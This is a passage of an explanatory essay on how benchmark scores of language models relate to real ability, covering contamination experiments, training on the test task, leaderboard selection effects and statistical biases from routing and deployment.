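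Psychologists face a similar problem with traits such as openness to experience, which nobody can measure directly. They call such a quantity a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Kearns applies two of their standard checks to language models. Scores on different mathematics benchmarks should correlate with one another, and they should correlate less with scores on history benchmarks. If all benchmarks correlate equally with one another, there is little reason to believe in a separate mathematical ability.

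The simplest statistical version of this idea is the latent factor model:

$$x = Lf + e$$

For each language model, $x$ is the list of observed scores and $f$ is a shorter list of unobserved abilities, called factors. The matrix $L$ gives how strongly each score depends on each ability, and $e$ is error. Ilić and Gignac, whose work Kearns describes, fitted a factor model of this kind to 591 language models and found one factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in results. They named it "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in human intelligence testing.

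Kearns doubts that this is an ability. In data on 4,395 language models, an ordinary factor analysis again produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the tests shared. This factor also correlated more closely than any other with the number of parameters in a model, a measure of its size. Kearns concludes that the general factor is mostly a proxy for size. An alternative analysis, which included size and replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves, found three substantial factors that explained 41%, 36% and 14%. However, a version with the curves but without size found almost the same three, so most of the difference seems to come from the choice of curve. The number of "capabilities" found in the data therefore depends partly on which curve a statistician chooses.

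A factor that fits the data well isn't necessarily a cause. Kearns puts "causing" in scare quotes when writing about capabilities and scores because the analysis is purely observational. Future studies might get better causal evidence by changing the parts of a neural network linked to a capability and observing whether the scores change. The tests in this dataset were also contrived puzzles, so we can learn little from the factors about real work.

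Capability can still go in the graph, which needs every common cause of score and outcome, measured or not. But capability also has several versions, because a developer can increase it by building a larger model, adding data or giving better feedback during training. Models trained in two of these ways may do equally well on fresh test questions but not on letters. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* describes the same difficulty in a trial of exercise rehabilitation. The researchers wanted to know how much of the benefit came from patients being more active. They had to assume that every way of reaching a given level of activity would have the same effect on the use of the legs, which they thought was at best approximately true. The arrow from capability to the letters can pass Ramos's test, but no one can estimate "the effect of capability" without specifying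 a change in training.

### A question of cause or of test validity?

Frauen and colleagues argue that many decisions about language models are causal questions, because developers want to know what would happen if they changed something. They use the same three variables throughout. $X$ is the context, such as the user's query, $A$ is the choice somebody makes, and $Y$ is the result. The usual target is

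$$E[Y(a) - Y(a')]$$

which is the average difference between the results of choosing $a$ and choosing $a'$. Stating the problem this way forces people to list their assumptions, and sometimes to admit that the data can't answer the question. When people rate models' answers, for example, they may skip the hardest or longest ones, and the missing ratings can distort the ranking. In all of these examples, the choice is something a developer can actually change, such as the mixture of training data, the wording of a prompt or the model that handles a query. Scores appear only as results, or as substitutes for results. The framework therefore has a natural place for the choice between two models and no obvious use for an effect of the score.

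The alternative is to ask what a score entitles people to conclude. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat benchmarks as measuring instruments, like psychological tests, and write the reasoning as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

This arrow means logical implication, not causation. The measurements $M(F)$ of a set of models, together with the assumptions $A$, imply the conclusion $I$. Going from a score to a decision takes several steps, each with its own conditions. First, the score must hold for new questions of the same kind. This requires test data independent of the model, so contamination can invalidate the argument at this step. The score must also hold on other relevant benchmarks, and then for the task the benchmarks represent. Finally, a rule for acting on the scores must reflect what the user values, treat different groups fairly and have no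 harmful wider effects.

When the evidence for a step is weak, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend drawing a narrower conclusion. Their main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures. Other researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method and found that models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore trust the ranking more than the scores.

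The validity approach is the better guide for inferring ability from a score. It doesn't require anyone to imagine setting a score, and it treats contamination as one of several ways a measurement can go wrong. The two approaches also overlap. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe one account of validity on which a test is valid if the attribute it measures causes the result, which is the arrow from capability to score. They prefer an account based on arguments for practical purposes but regard the two accounts as compatible.

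The final step, from ability to decision, necessarily raises causal questions. A rule such as "buy the model with the highest score" reflects what the company values only if following it leads to better letters than choosing in some other way would. Checking this requires comparing what would happen under the two rules. This is the kind of comparison Frauen and colleagues define, with the purchasing rule as the choice and the letters as the result.

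## How much does contamination change a score, and how is that known?

Practically everyone in the field accepts that a model can score higher after training on a benchmark's answers. A buyer comparing scores of 85% and 78% also needs to know whether contamination could account for all seven points of the difference or less than one. Researchers have studied this by contaminating models on purpose. The effects ranged from almost nothing to nearly the whole score, depending on how often the answers appeared in training, at what stage and in what form.

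### Planting the answers

In the LeakScale experiment, Singh trained each adapter on the private answers to half of the programming tasks, and compared results on the same tasks with and without the leak. Each task had an arbitrary code, and the leaked list paired the code with its correct value. Each leaked value appeared 64 times during an adapter's training.

Singh tested two models, Mistral 7B and the larger Gemma 4 31B, in two programming languages. The last two columns below give the gain when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and when Singh gave new names to the data fields they used:

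| Model and language | Correct without leak | Correct with leak | Gain, in points | Gain when paraphrased | Gain when renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

Without the leak, the models did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. None of the 95% confidence intervals for the gains includes zero. Gemma gained over three times as much as Mistral in SQL but less than Mistral in Python, so an evaluator can't subtract a standard correction from a contaminated score.

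The gains are small for 64 repetitions. If a model either recalls a value or guesses, recalling a share $r$ of the values raises its accuracy by $0.75r$, so these models recalled only about 4% to 14% of them. Singh ran the adapters at a "scale" of 0.28 to 0.44, which presumably weakened their influence and may partly explain the small gains. Other settings might have produced quite different effects.

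The same reasoning gives a rough idea of what contamination could do for a more able model. Recall only helps with questions the model would otherwise get wrong. If ability alone would give a score of $s$, and the model recalls a share $r$ of the answers regardless of difficulty, contamination adds

$$r(1 - s)$$

For a model that would score 78% without recalling any answers, recalling 4% to 14% of them adds only about one to three points. It would have to recall nearly a third of them to reach 85%. The arrow from contamination to score is the same for weak and strong models, but the same rate of recall raises a weak model's score much more.

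Singh acknowledges that the experiment measures the effect of a leak imposed after a model's main training, not the average effect of leaks that occur naturally on the web. The models also chose from four values instead of writing programs. Singh trained only one adapter on each half of the tasks, so the confidence intervals leave out variation from repeating the training. Each adapter learned hundreds of values together, and these may have interfered with one another, so leaking a single question might have a different effect.

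### Copies of a whole test set

Contamination often happens while a developer is first training a model on a huge collection of web text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reproduced this stage on a small scale in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. The test set has 5,000 problems, each with a worked solution. The models had to write their own solutions, so guessing was almost useless.

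With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as clean ones. At around 100 copies their scores jumped, and the most heavily contaminated models solved nearly every problem.

A hundred copies of the test set is a very large amount for models this small. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest's. They would make up about 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token training set, a realistic size for a commercial model. The share seems to matter as well as the number of copies, because further training on fresh text weakened the effect of heavy contamination. But larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, so the threshold for a commercial model could be higher or lower than 100.

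Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the correct solutions, which responded to much less contamination than the score did. On this measure, nearly all the models trained on even one copy did better than the estimated best that unlimited training on clean text could achieve. That estimate comes from extending a curve fitted to small models, but the result suggests that contamination can change what a model has learned well before it changes the score.

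This is probably because a memorised solution earns a mark only if the model reproduces all of it. A model with a 99% chance of reproducing each token correctly has a 37% chance of completing a 100-token solution and a 2% chance of completing a 400-token one. This calculation is simplified, since heavily contaminated models become more certain as they go along, but long solutions were still harder to reproduce.

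The size of the effect also depends partly on the evaluator's settings, such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1 for the largest model trained on 316 copies, its accuracy fell by about 45% on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by almost 100% on those with solutions of 400 tokens.

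### Why the studies disagree about rewording

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the contaminated models on two altered versions of the problems, one with new wording and the same numbers, and one with the same wording but new numbers and therefore new answers. The models solved at most 0.04% of the problems in either version, even after training on 316 copies. Singh's models, by contrast, kept all or nearly all of their advantage when the tasks were paraphrased.

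Models failed on problems with new numbers, where the solution they had memorised was now wrong. More surprisingly, they also failed on problems with new wording, where the old solution was still right. They had apparently tied each solution to the exact text of the problem. Singh's paraphrases left the arbitrary code and its correct value unchanged. Half of the training examples had also asked for the value without the rest of the task, so training favoured learning the link between code and value and ignoring everything else.

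Singh's models also needed to recall only one value, and they were at least 20 times as large as those of Schaeffer and colleagues. Large models may be better at recognising an old problem in new words. Neither study tried both kinds of rewording on the same models, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from size.

On a real benchmark, a score that does not drop after rewording is only weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, because a reworded question may still contain an unusual name or number that the model associates with the answer. Singh's results for renamed data fields show that the choice of rewording matters. The gain fell by about half for Gemma in SQL and by more than half for Mistral in Python, but hardly changed in the other two combinations of model and language.

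### Training on the test task

A model can also get better at a benchmark without seeing any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models, which are models that have not had the further training that turns them into chat assistants. They used two benchmarks: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained with more computation generally score higher, so they compared newer and older models with this equation:

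$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in its main training, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Models start to do better than guessing when $\log C$ passes $c_e$. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

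Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models, which means they trained them further on a smaller set of material. To prepare them for MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards $\theta$ was close to zero on both benchmarks and not statistically significant.

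A further test makes contamination an unlikely explanation for most of the newer models' advantage on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the test compared the probabilities a model assigned to each full answer. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models pulled ahead. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models lost their clear advantage. Memorising the questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem mainly to have been better at answering questions in the lettered multiple-choice format.

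They also recreated the gap between newer and older models by fine-tuning a group of older models and comparing them with the same models without fine-tuning. The difference was about as large, and it disappeared after they fine-tuned both groups further.

### The causal graph behind the adjustment

In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give a causal graph for this argument with four variables: whether the model is new ($N$), computation ($C$), the amount of training on the test task ($T$) and accuracy ($A$). $N$ has arrows to the other three, $C$ has arrows to $T$ and $A$, and $T$ has an arrow to $A$. These six arrows are all that are possible with the variables in that order, so among these variables the graph makes none of the risky omissions that Tennant and colleagues warn about. But it assumes that the variables have no other common causes, and a developer's skill, for example,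 might affect both $T$ and $A$.

Nobody can observe $T$ directly, because developers rarely publish their training data and it's unclear how much any given text resembles a test. But a researcher can change it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat the fine-tuning as the operation $do(T=t)$, which gives every model the same amount of training on the test task. If we combine the constants with the terms for computation, their equations are

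$$T = g(C) + \phi N + \delta, \qquad A = h(C) + \psi N + \gamma T + \varepsilon$$

After fine-tuning, $T$ is the same for every model, so any remaining difference between newer and older models at equal computation is $\psi$. This is the direct effect of being new, meaning the part that doesn't pass through $T$. The part that does pass through $T$ comes from comparing each model's score before and after fine-tuning. Leaving out the noise in $A$, this difference is

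$$A - A_{do(T=t)} = \gamma(T - t) = \gamma g(C) + \gamma\phi N + \gamma\delta - \gamma t$$

so the coefficient on $N$ is $\gamma\phi$, the effect of being new that passes through training on the test task. The estimates were 7.1 points for MMLU and 16.8 for GSM8K. The estimates of the direct effect were −0.4 and 0.0.

The direct effect on GSM8K has a standard error of 3.2 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −6 to +6. Newer models could still be several points better at school mathematics for other reasons. The MMLU interval is much narrower, about two points either side of the estimate.

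This interpretation also assumes saturation. Some models had already trained a lot on the test task, so fine-tuning makes $T$ equal only if more training eventually stops making a difference and every model reached that point. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite older models catching up as evidence, but this is partly circular because the catching up is also the finding they want to explain. The experiment in which they created a gap and then removed it is better evidence, since they knew which models had received the extra training.

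The estimate also depends on the assumption that fine-tuning a finished model resembles training on the test task during its main training. In support of this, a computer program that used computation and accuracy to tell fine-tuned older models from newer ones was right only about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

A more serious difficulty is that training on 600,000 mathematics problems may make a model better at mathematics. If so, the older models may have caught up by gaining a useful ability that the newer ones already had. Equal scores after fine-tuning would then be no reason to dismiss the newer models' original advantage, especially for a buyer who plans to use a model without further training. The change of format makes this less of a worry for MMLU, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had no similar test for GSM8K. They don't regard training on the test task as cheating.

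The adjustment also worked less well on some other benchmarks, shrinking the newer models' advantage by only 19% on MMLU Pro and 33% on the hardest part of MATH. The advantage remained significant on both. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining gap was smaller and no longer significant. This suggests that fine-tuning can equalise models only if the fine-tuning questions resemble the test closely enough.

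### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the adjustment into a general method. Before testing 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned every model on training questions from that benchmark. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the model rankings from pairs of benchmarks. The average tau was 0.52 with ordinary testing and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in the same order rose from 76% to 88% on average.

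Consistent rankings aren't necessarily useful to the buyer. Zhang and colleagues say their method measures a model's potential after adaptation, and they still recommend ordinary testing to judge whether a model is ready to use. Potential probably matters more to a company that will fine-tune its model on thousands of old letters, while current performance matters more to one that will only write instructions for it. Zhang and colleagues studied models with at most 14 billion parameters, and they note that many benchmarks have no training questions and that some companies make their models hard to fine-tune.

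The method also equalises training on the test task but not contamination. A model that has memorised the test answers may retain them after fine-tuning, though some forgetting is likely. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, but those models were very small, and larger ones might forget less.

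Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a version of the method that requires only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training favours those that earn a reward. The model practises first on that question and then on the benchmark's questions, where the reward goes to whichever answer it gives most often. In the original method, the choice of training material changed one model's accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems by more than 16 points, and Wang and Heckel wanted to avoid this sensitivity. In their version, changing the initial example made a difference of less than one point.

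Wang and Heckel applied their procedure to versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. Earlier papers had reported that these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After all the models had gone through the procedure, most of that advantage disappeared, although the version trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Because the 27-point figure comes from earlier papers, differences in how people ran the tests may explain part of the change.

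Practising on the most common answer can also fail. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first step for a small model on a medical benchmark, the model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. They also warn that the method doesn't suit programming, where the most common answer is a poor guide to whether the code is correct.

Developers might respond to a new testing procedure by finding new ways to prepare for it. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) analyses this as a game in which each developer has a model of fixed hidden quality and can spend money to raise its score. Under current testing, the game has no equilibrium, so at least one developer can always gain by changing its spending. If the benchmark's organisers fine-tune every model before testing it, the game has a single equilibrium under mild conditions, and that equilibrium ranks the models by quality. This is a mathematical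 result about an idealised game, which assumes that each model has one underlying quality.

### Audits without an experiment

Most people checking a model for contamination can't retrain it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most developers don't publish how much their training data overlaps with test data, and that outsiders can't calculate the overlap without access to that data. Auditors therefore look for signs of contamination in how the finished model behaves.

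*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes the share of a benchmark added to a model's training data from the share of an audit's questions that the model has already seen. An auditor can vary the share of seen questions by swapping questions in and out, which shows how much contamination the audit can detect. Measuring how more contamination affects a model requires training separate models with different amounts of it.

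In an unusually careful audit, *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmark set-ups on a leaderboard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools). They checked whether answers could have leaked through training, searches during the test or the testing software, and couldn't rule out any of these routes for any of the nine. They confirmed a leak in four, always through the testing software.

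They then looked for signs that models remembered SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They matched its tasks with similar problems from the same software projects that weren't in the benchmark, and asked two models which files needed changing. They dropped 98 of the 199 pairs because one of the descriptions gave away a file, and one more because both tasks concerned the same problem. In the remaining 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 named a correct file among its first three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for this 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23 points.

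If the results varied as much in a larger sample, narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take almost 700 pairs, more than the benchmark has tasks. A larger sample also wouldn't show what caused the gap. People chose the benchmark's tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which would make the tasks easier even for a model that had never seen them. The comparison tasks were public too, so the models may also have seen those in training, which would hide some of the effect of contamination. The gap could therefore overstate or understate that effect.

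Yang and colleagues also asked the models to reproduce the original fixes. Human reviewers found five responses that seemed to do so, but the scoring program recognised only one of them, so Yang and colleagues drew no conclusions from this part of the audit. They also say their results as a whole don't establish that the models trained on the benchmark, or that such training had a causal effect or inflated any scores.

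This was the right decision, even though hardly anyone doubts that contamination affects scores. Clearer descriptions could have caused the entire 10-point increase. Someone applying Ramos's criterion loosely could have treated the increase as evidence about contamination just because contamination is known to raise scores.

### What agreement supplied and what took an intervention

Because researchers agreed that contamination affects scores, they had good reason to study it and a reasonable expectation about the direction of its effect. But they didn't learn from that agreement about the threshold near 100 copies in small models, the difference between Gemma and Mistral, or the conditions under which rewording makes the effect disappear. Singh's experiment didn't depend on agreement, since someone who doubted the causal arrow could have learned about it from the same comparison.

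Agreement that contamination raises scores may even have distracted people from another cause. In June 2024 the company Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks on its popular leaderboard, partly because of concerns about contamination. It considered two of the new benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, unlikely to be contaminated, since access to GPQA's questions is restricted and MuSR was very recent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models still beat older ones on both at equal computation, and that the advantage vanished after fine-tuning. Contamination can raise scores, but it was probably not the main reason for these gaps. Both explanations predict that newer models will score higher, so separating them required an intervention on training.

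None of the experiments involved the models our buyer is considering. Applying their results to a commercial model means judging that it would respond to leaked answers as Mistral did, or as a model with 344 million parameters did. Experts might help judge this, but they would have to agree on how similar the models are, which is much harder than agreeing that the arrow exists.

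## How does selection change what scores seem to say about deployment?

A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. A company then deploys some models and rejects others, and software may route different queries to different deployed models. Each of these steps affects which results a buyer can learn from. The remaining results can mislead even if no model has trained on the test and nearly everyone agrees that more able models do better work.

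### Publishing the best of many scores

Suppose a developer has several variants of a model, all with a true score of 80%. Luck moves each measured score to 78% or 82% with equal probability. A single variant's measured score averages 80%. The higher of two scores averages 81%, because at least one of them is 82% three times out of four. The highest of ten scores is almost always 82%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, prove the general result. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one score is at most $x$, the best of $N$ independent scores exceeds the average score by

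$$\int \left(F(x) - F(x)^N\right) dx$$

on average. A number between 0 and 1 gets smaller when raised to a power above one, so the excess is positive whenever luck plays any part.

Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard since renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into ratings. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, ignoring ties. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected matchups from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Developers could withdraw a variant without its score becoming public. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

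The paper gives two figures for how much a developer gains in a simulation by choosing the best variant. The gain is about 100 points from ten variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and an appendix.

Singh and colleagues also submitted models to the live leaderboard as a test. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising. Two different variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

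### Luck or a better model?

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point gain came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It added that any developer may test several variants, and that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. The overlap supports the view that the difference between the copies was luck, but a developer can still benefit from that luck by publishing only the higher rating.

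The operator's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes choosing a lucky variant from choosing a truly better one, and describes the second as part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues make the same distinction in an appendix that helps settle much of the dispute. They calculate that a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. For 50 identical variants, their approximation puts the highest rating 17.7 points too high through luck alone. This is an overestimate, as an exact calculation for normally distributed errors gives about 14 points, close to the operator's 11. A model with a lead of 11 to 18 points wins only 52% or 53% of votes.

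If the variants' true ratings also differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the approximation gives a gain of about 56 points from choosing the best of 50. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain bias. But with normally distributed scores, the share due to luck is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2} = \frac{6.3^2}{20^2 + 6.3^2} \approx 9\%$$

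The rest comes from a real ability to win votes. The operator is therefore right that luck explains little of a large gain, at least after thousands of votes. But the 20-point spread is an assumption that outsiders can't check without the ratings of the withdrawn variants.

A model that really is better at winning votes still may not help our buyer. Testing many variants finds the one that Arena's visitors like best, and they may like long, cheerful answers that would annoy a customer with a billing problem. The Llama 4 release shows how far a leaderboard score can be from what a buyer gets. Willison (2025) quotes the operator's statement that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder, the version without this optimisation did significantly worse when Meta submitted it. A company that chose Maverick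 for its original rating would have been relying on a different model's score.

The operator has changed its rules since the study. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) began marking a model's rating as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. By April 2026, the rule in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) covered every model tested anonymously before release, but no longer specified a number of votes. Developers may still test several variants and see the results privately. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, keeps these rules. Singh and colleagues had asked for more than this, including permanent publication of every variant's score and a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

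New votes reduce the effect of luck on a model's rating. If luck raised the rating by 14 points over the first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would lower it by about 7 on average, and a rating based only on the new votes would contain none of the original luck. But the new votes don't show how many variants the developer tried, and because they come from the same kind of voter, they can't show whether the winner is good at answering letters.

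### Winners on fixed benchmarks

The leader of a large benchmark is likely to have been lucky even if every developer submits only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* how much this luck inflates the leading score. They repeatedly draw random samples of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models again on each sample, and measure how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the whole benchmark. They then scale this excess down because the samples are smaller than the benchmark.

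In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, two of 173 entries shared the lead with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues correct this to 78.3%. That 0.9-point correction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. The benchmark can't reliably rank the 13 entries in the leading group against each other.

Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks. This kind of luck alone would rarely explain the seven-point gap between our buyer's two models. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winner's average error was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The correction doesn't cover contamination or the hidden testing of variants, which can add bias.

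Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants a company could have tried on a fixed benchmark before its lead stopped being good evidence that it had a better model than its competitor. They do this because outsiders don't know how many variants the company actually tried. The answer depends on how similar the variants are. Two nearly identical models miss nearly the same questions, so testing the second gives the company little chance of a higher score by luck. (On Arena, identical models can get different ratings because they face different prompts and voters.) In the scenarios Yang and Chen consider, 27 related variants require as large a lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

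Yang and Chen applied their method to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, comparing neighbouring models from different developers. Of 394 such comparisons, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming no hidden variants. The leader in the leaderboard's first version did pass the ordinary test. But if its developer had tried 27 variants, the lead would still be good evidence only if the scores of every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Arena, and Yang and Chen don't claim that this developer tried that many. Their method assumes that the developer fixed its list of variants in advance, so it doesn't cover a developer that builds new variants in response to its scores.

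### Giving models different tasks

Two scores are hard to compare if the models were tested on different tasks. Arena's prompts change over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Models also stop appearing in battles. Of 243 public models, 205 appeared in an average of ten or fewer battles over seven weeks in spring 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

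Singh and colleagues simulated how retiring models can distort a ranking. In their example, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% on another. Early battles mostly use the first type and later ones the second. If D is retired halfway through, B keeps its early wins and avoids most of the losses it would have had later, so it ranks higher than it should. Arena now publishes a list of retired models and says it reweights the votes so that the way it chooses models for battles doesn't bias the ratings. But reweighting can't show how a retired model would have handled prompts unlike any it was given.

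Companies create the same problem when a router sends harder queries to a larger model, as in the example from Frauen and colleagues. Suppose a company's router handles 500 easy and 500 hard letters:

| Letters | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 of 100 right (90%) | 340 of 400 right (85%) |
| Hard | 240 of 400 right (60%) | 40 of 100 right (40%) |
| All | 330 of 500 right (66%) | 380 of 500 right (76%) |

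The smaller model has the better overall record only because it received most of the easy letters. The adjustment formula weights easy and hard letters equally for both models, which gives 75% for the larger model and 62.5% for the smaller one. The adjustment works because the company knows how hard each letter was and whether each answer was right.

Now suppose the company learns whether an answer was right only when the customer rates it. Customers rate every answer, except that two-thirds of them give up without leaving a rating when the smaller model gets a hard letter wrong. The smaller model's record on hard letters becomes 40 right out of 60 rated, or 67%, compared with 60% for the larger model. After adjusting for difficulty, the company would estimate 76% for the smaller model and 75% for the larger, although the larger is 12.5 points better.

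Adjustment fails here because the formula needs the success rate among all letters of a given difficulty, and the company has only the rate among those with a rating. If $A$ is the model, $L$ the difficulty, $Y$ whether the answer was right and $R=1$ means that the customer rated it, then

$$P(Y \mid A, L, R=1) \neq P(Y \mid A, L)$$

Difficulty is the only confounder and the company has adjusted for it perfectly, so the remaining error comes from the missing ratings. For this reason, Frauen and colleagues list selectively observed outcomes separately from the non-random choice of model, and suggest modelling the missing data explicitly.

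The company could avoid measuring difficulty by sending a small share of letters to a randomly chosen model. It would still have to find out whether the unrated answers were right, for example by having staff check a random sample of them.

### Deploying only some systems

Selection can reverse an association even when there is no confounding at all. Suppose that half of all AI systems have high capability ($K=1$) and half are a good fit for the buyer's task ($F=1$), perhaps because they work well with the company's customer database. Capability and fit are independent. A system's chance of success, in per cent, is

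$$10 + 20K + 60F$$

Companies deploy a system if it has high capability, good fit or both:

| Capability | Fit | Chance of success | Deployed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | 90% | Yes |
| High | Poor | 30% | Yes |
| Low | Good | 70% | Yes |
| Low | Poor | 10% | No |

The four kinds of system are equally common. Among all systems, high-capability systems succeed 60% of the time and low-capability systems 40%, so capability raises the success rate by 20 points. Among deployed systems, high-capability systems still succeed 60% of the time, but low-capability systems succeed 70% of the time. Anyone who looks only at deployed systems will see the high-capability ones doing 10 points worse.

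Practically everyone would rightly accept the arrow from capability to success, and the effect is positive for every system. But the records include only deployed systems, and deployment is a collider because both capability and fit lead to it. Among the deployed systems, all of those with low capability have a good fit, compared with only half of those with high capability.

The effect among the deployed systems is also +20, not −10. If all of them had high capability, 70% would succeed on average, and if none did, 50% would.

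An analyst looking for confounders would find none, because nothing in the example affects both capability and success. There is therefore no backdoor path among all systems, and under the usual rule no adjustment is necessary. The analyst would be right that there is no confounding but would still report an effect with the wrong sign.

Adjusting for fit helps if somebody has recorded it. VanderWeele's disjunctive cause criterion would include fit, because fit affects success. Among deployed systems with a good fit, those with high capability succeed 90% of the time and those with low capability 70%, which gives the correct difference of 20 percentage points. The analyst can't make this comparison among systems with a poor fit, because companies rejected all the ones with low capability. The analyst could assume that capability has the same effect whatever the fit. This is true here, but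 the analyst can't confirm it from the records of deployed systems.

Some kinds of selection cannot be corrected by any such adjustment. If companies kept records only of systems that succeeded, the success rate in the records would be 100% at every level of capability and fit, so capability would appear to make no difference.

### What the missing records would add

Even a simple list of rejected systems would help. Suppose it shows that companies rejected one system in four, all of them with low capability, but doesn't show how they would have performed. Half of all systems with low capability are then on the list. If $x$ is the percentage of rejected systems that would have succeeded, the effect of capability in percentage points is

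$$60 - \frac{70 + x}{2}$$

The effect is +25 if none of the rejected systems would have succeeded and −25 if all of them would have. The list replaces the single estimate of −10 with a range that includes the true effect. It also shows that −10 is correct only if the rejected systems would have succeeded 70% of the time, as often as the deployed systems with low capability.

Experts could help narrow this range. The effect is positive if fewer than half of the rejected systems would have succeeded, and the people who rejected them may have good reasons to believe this. Their agreement on it would settle the sign of the effect, which their agreement about the causal arrow can't do.

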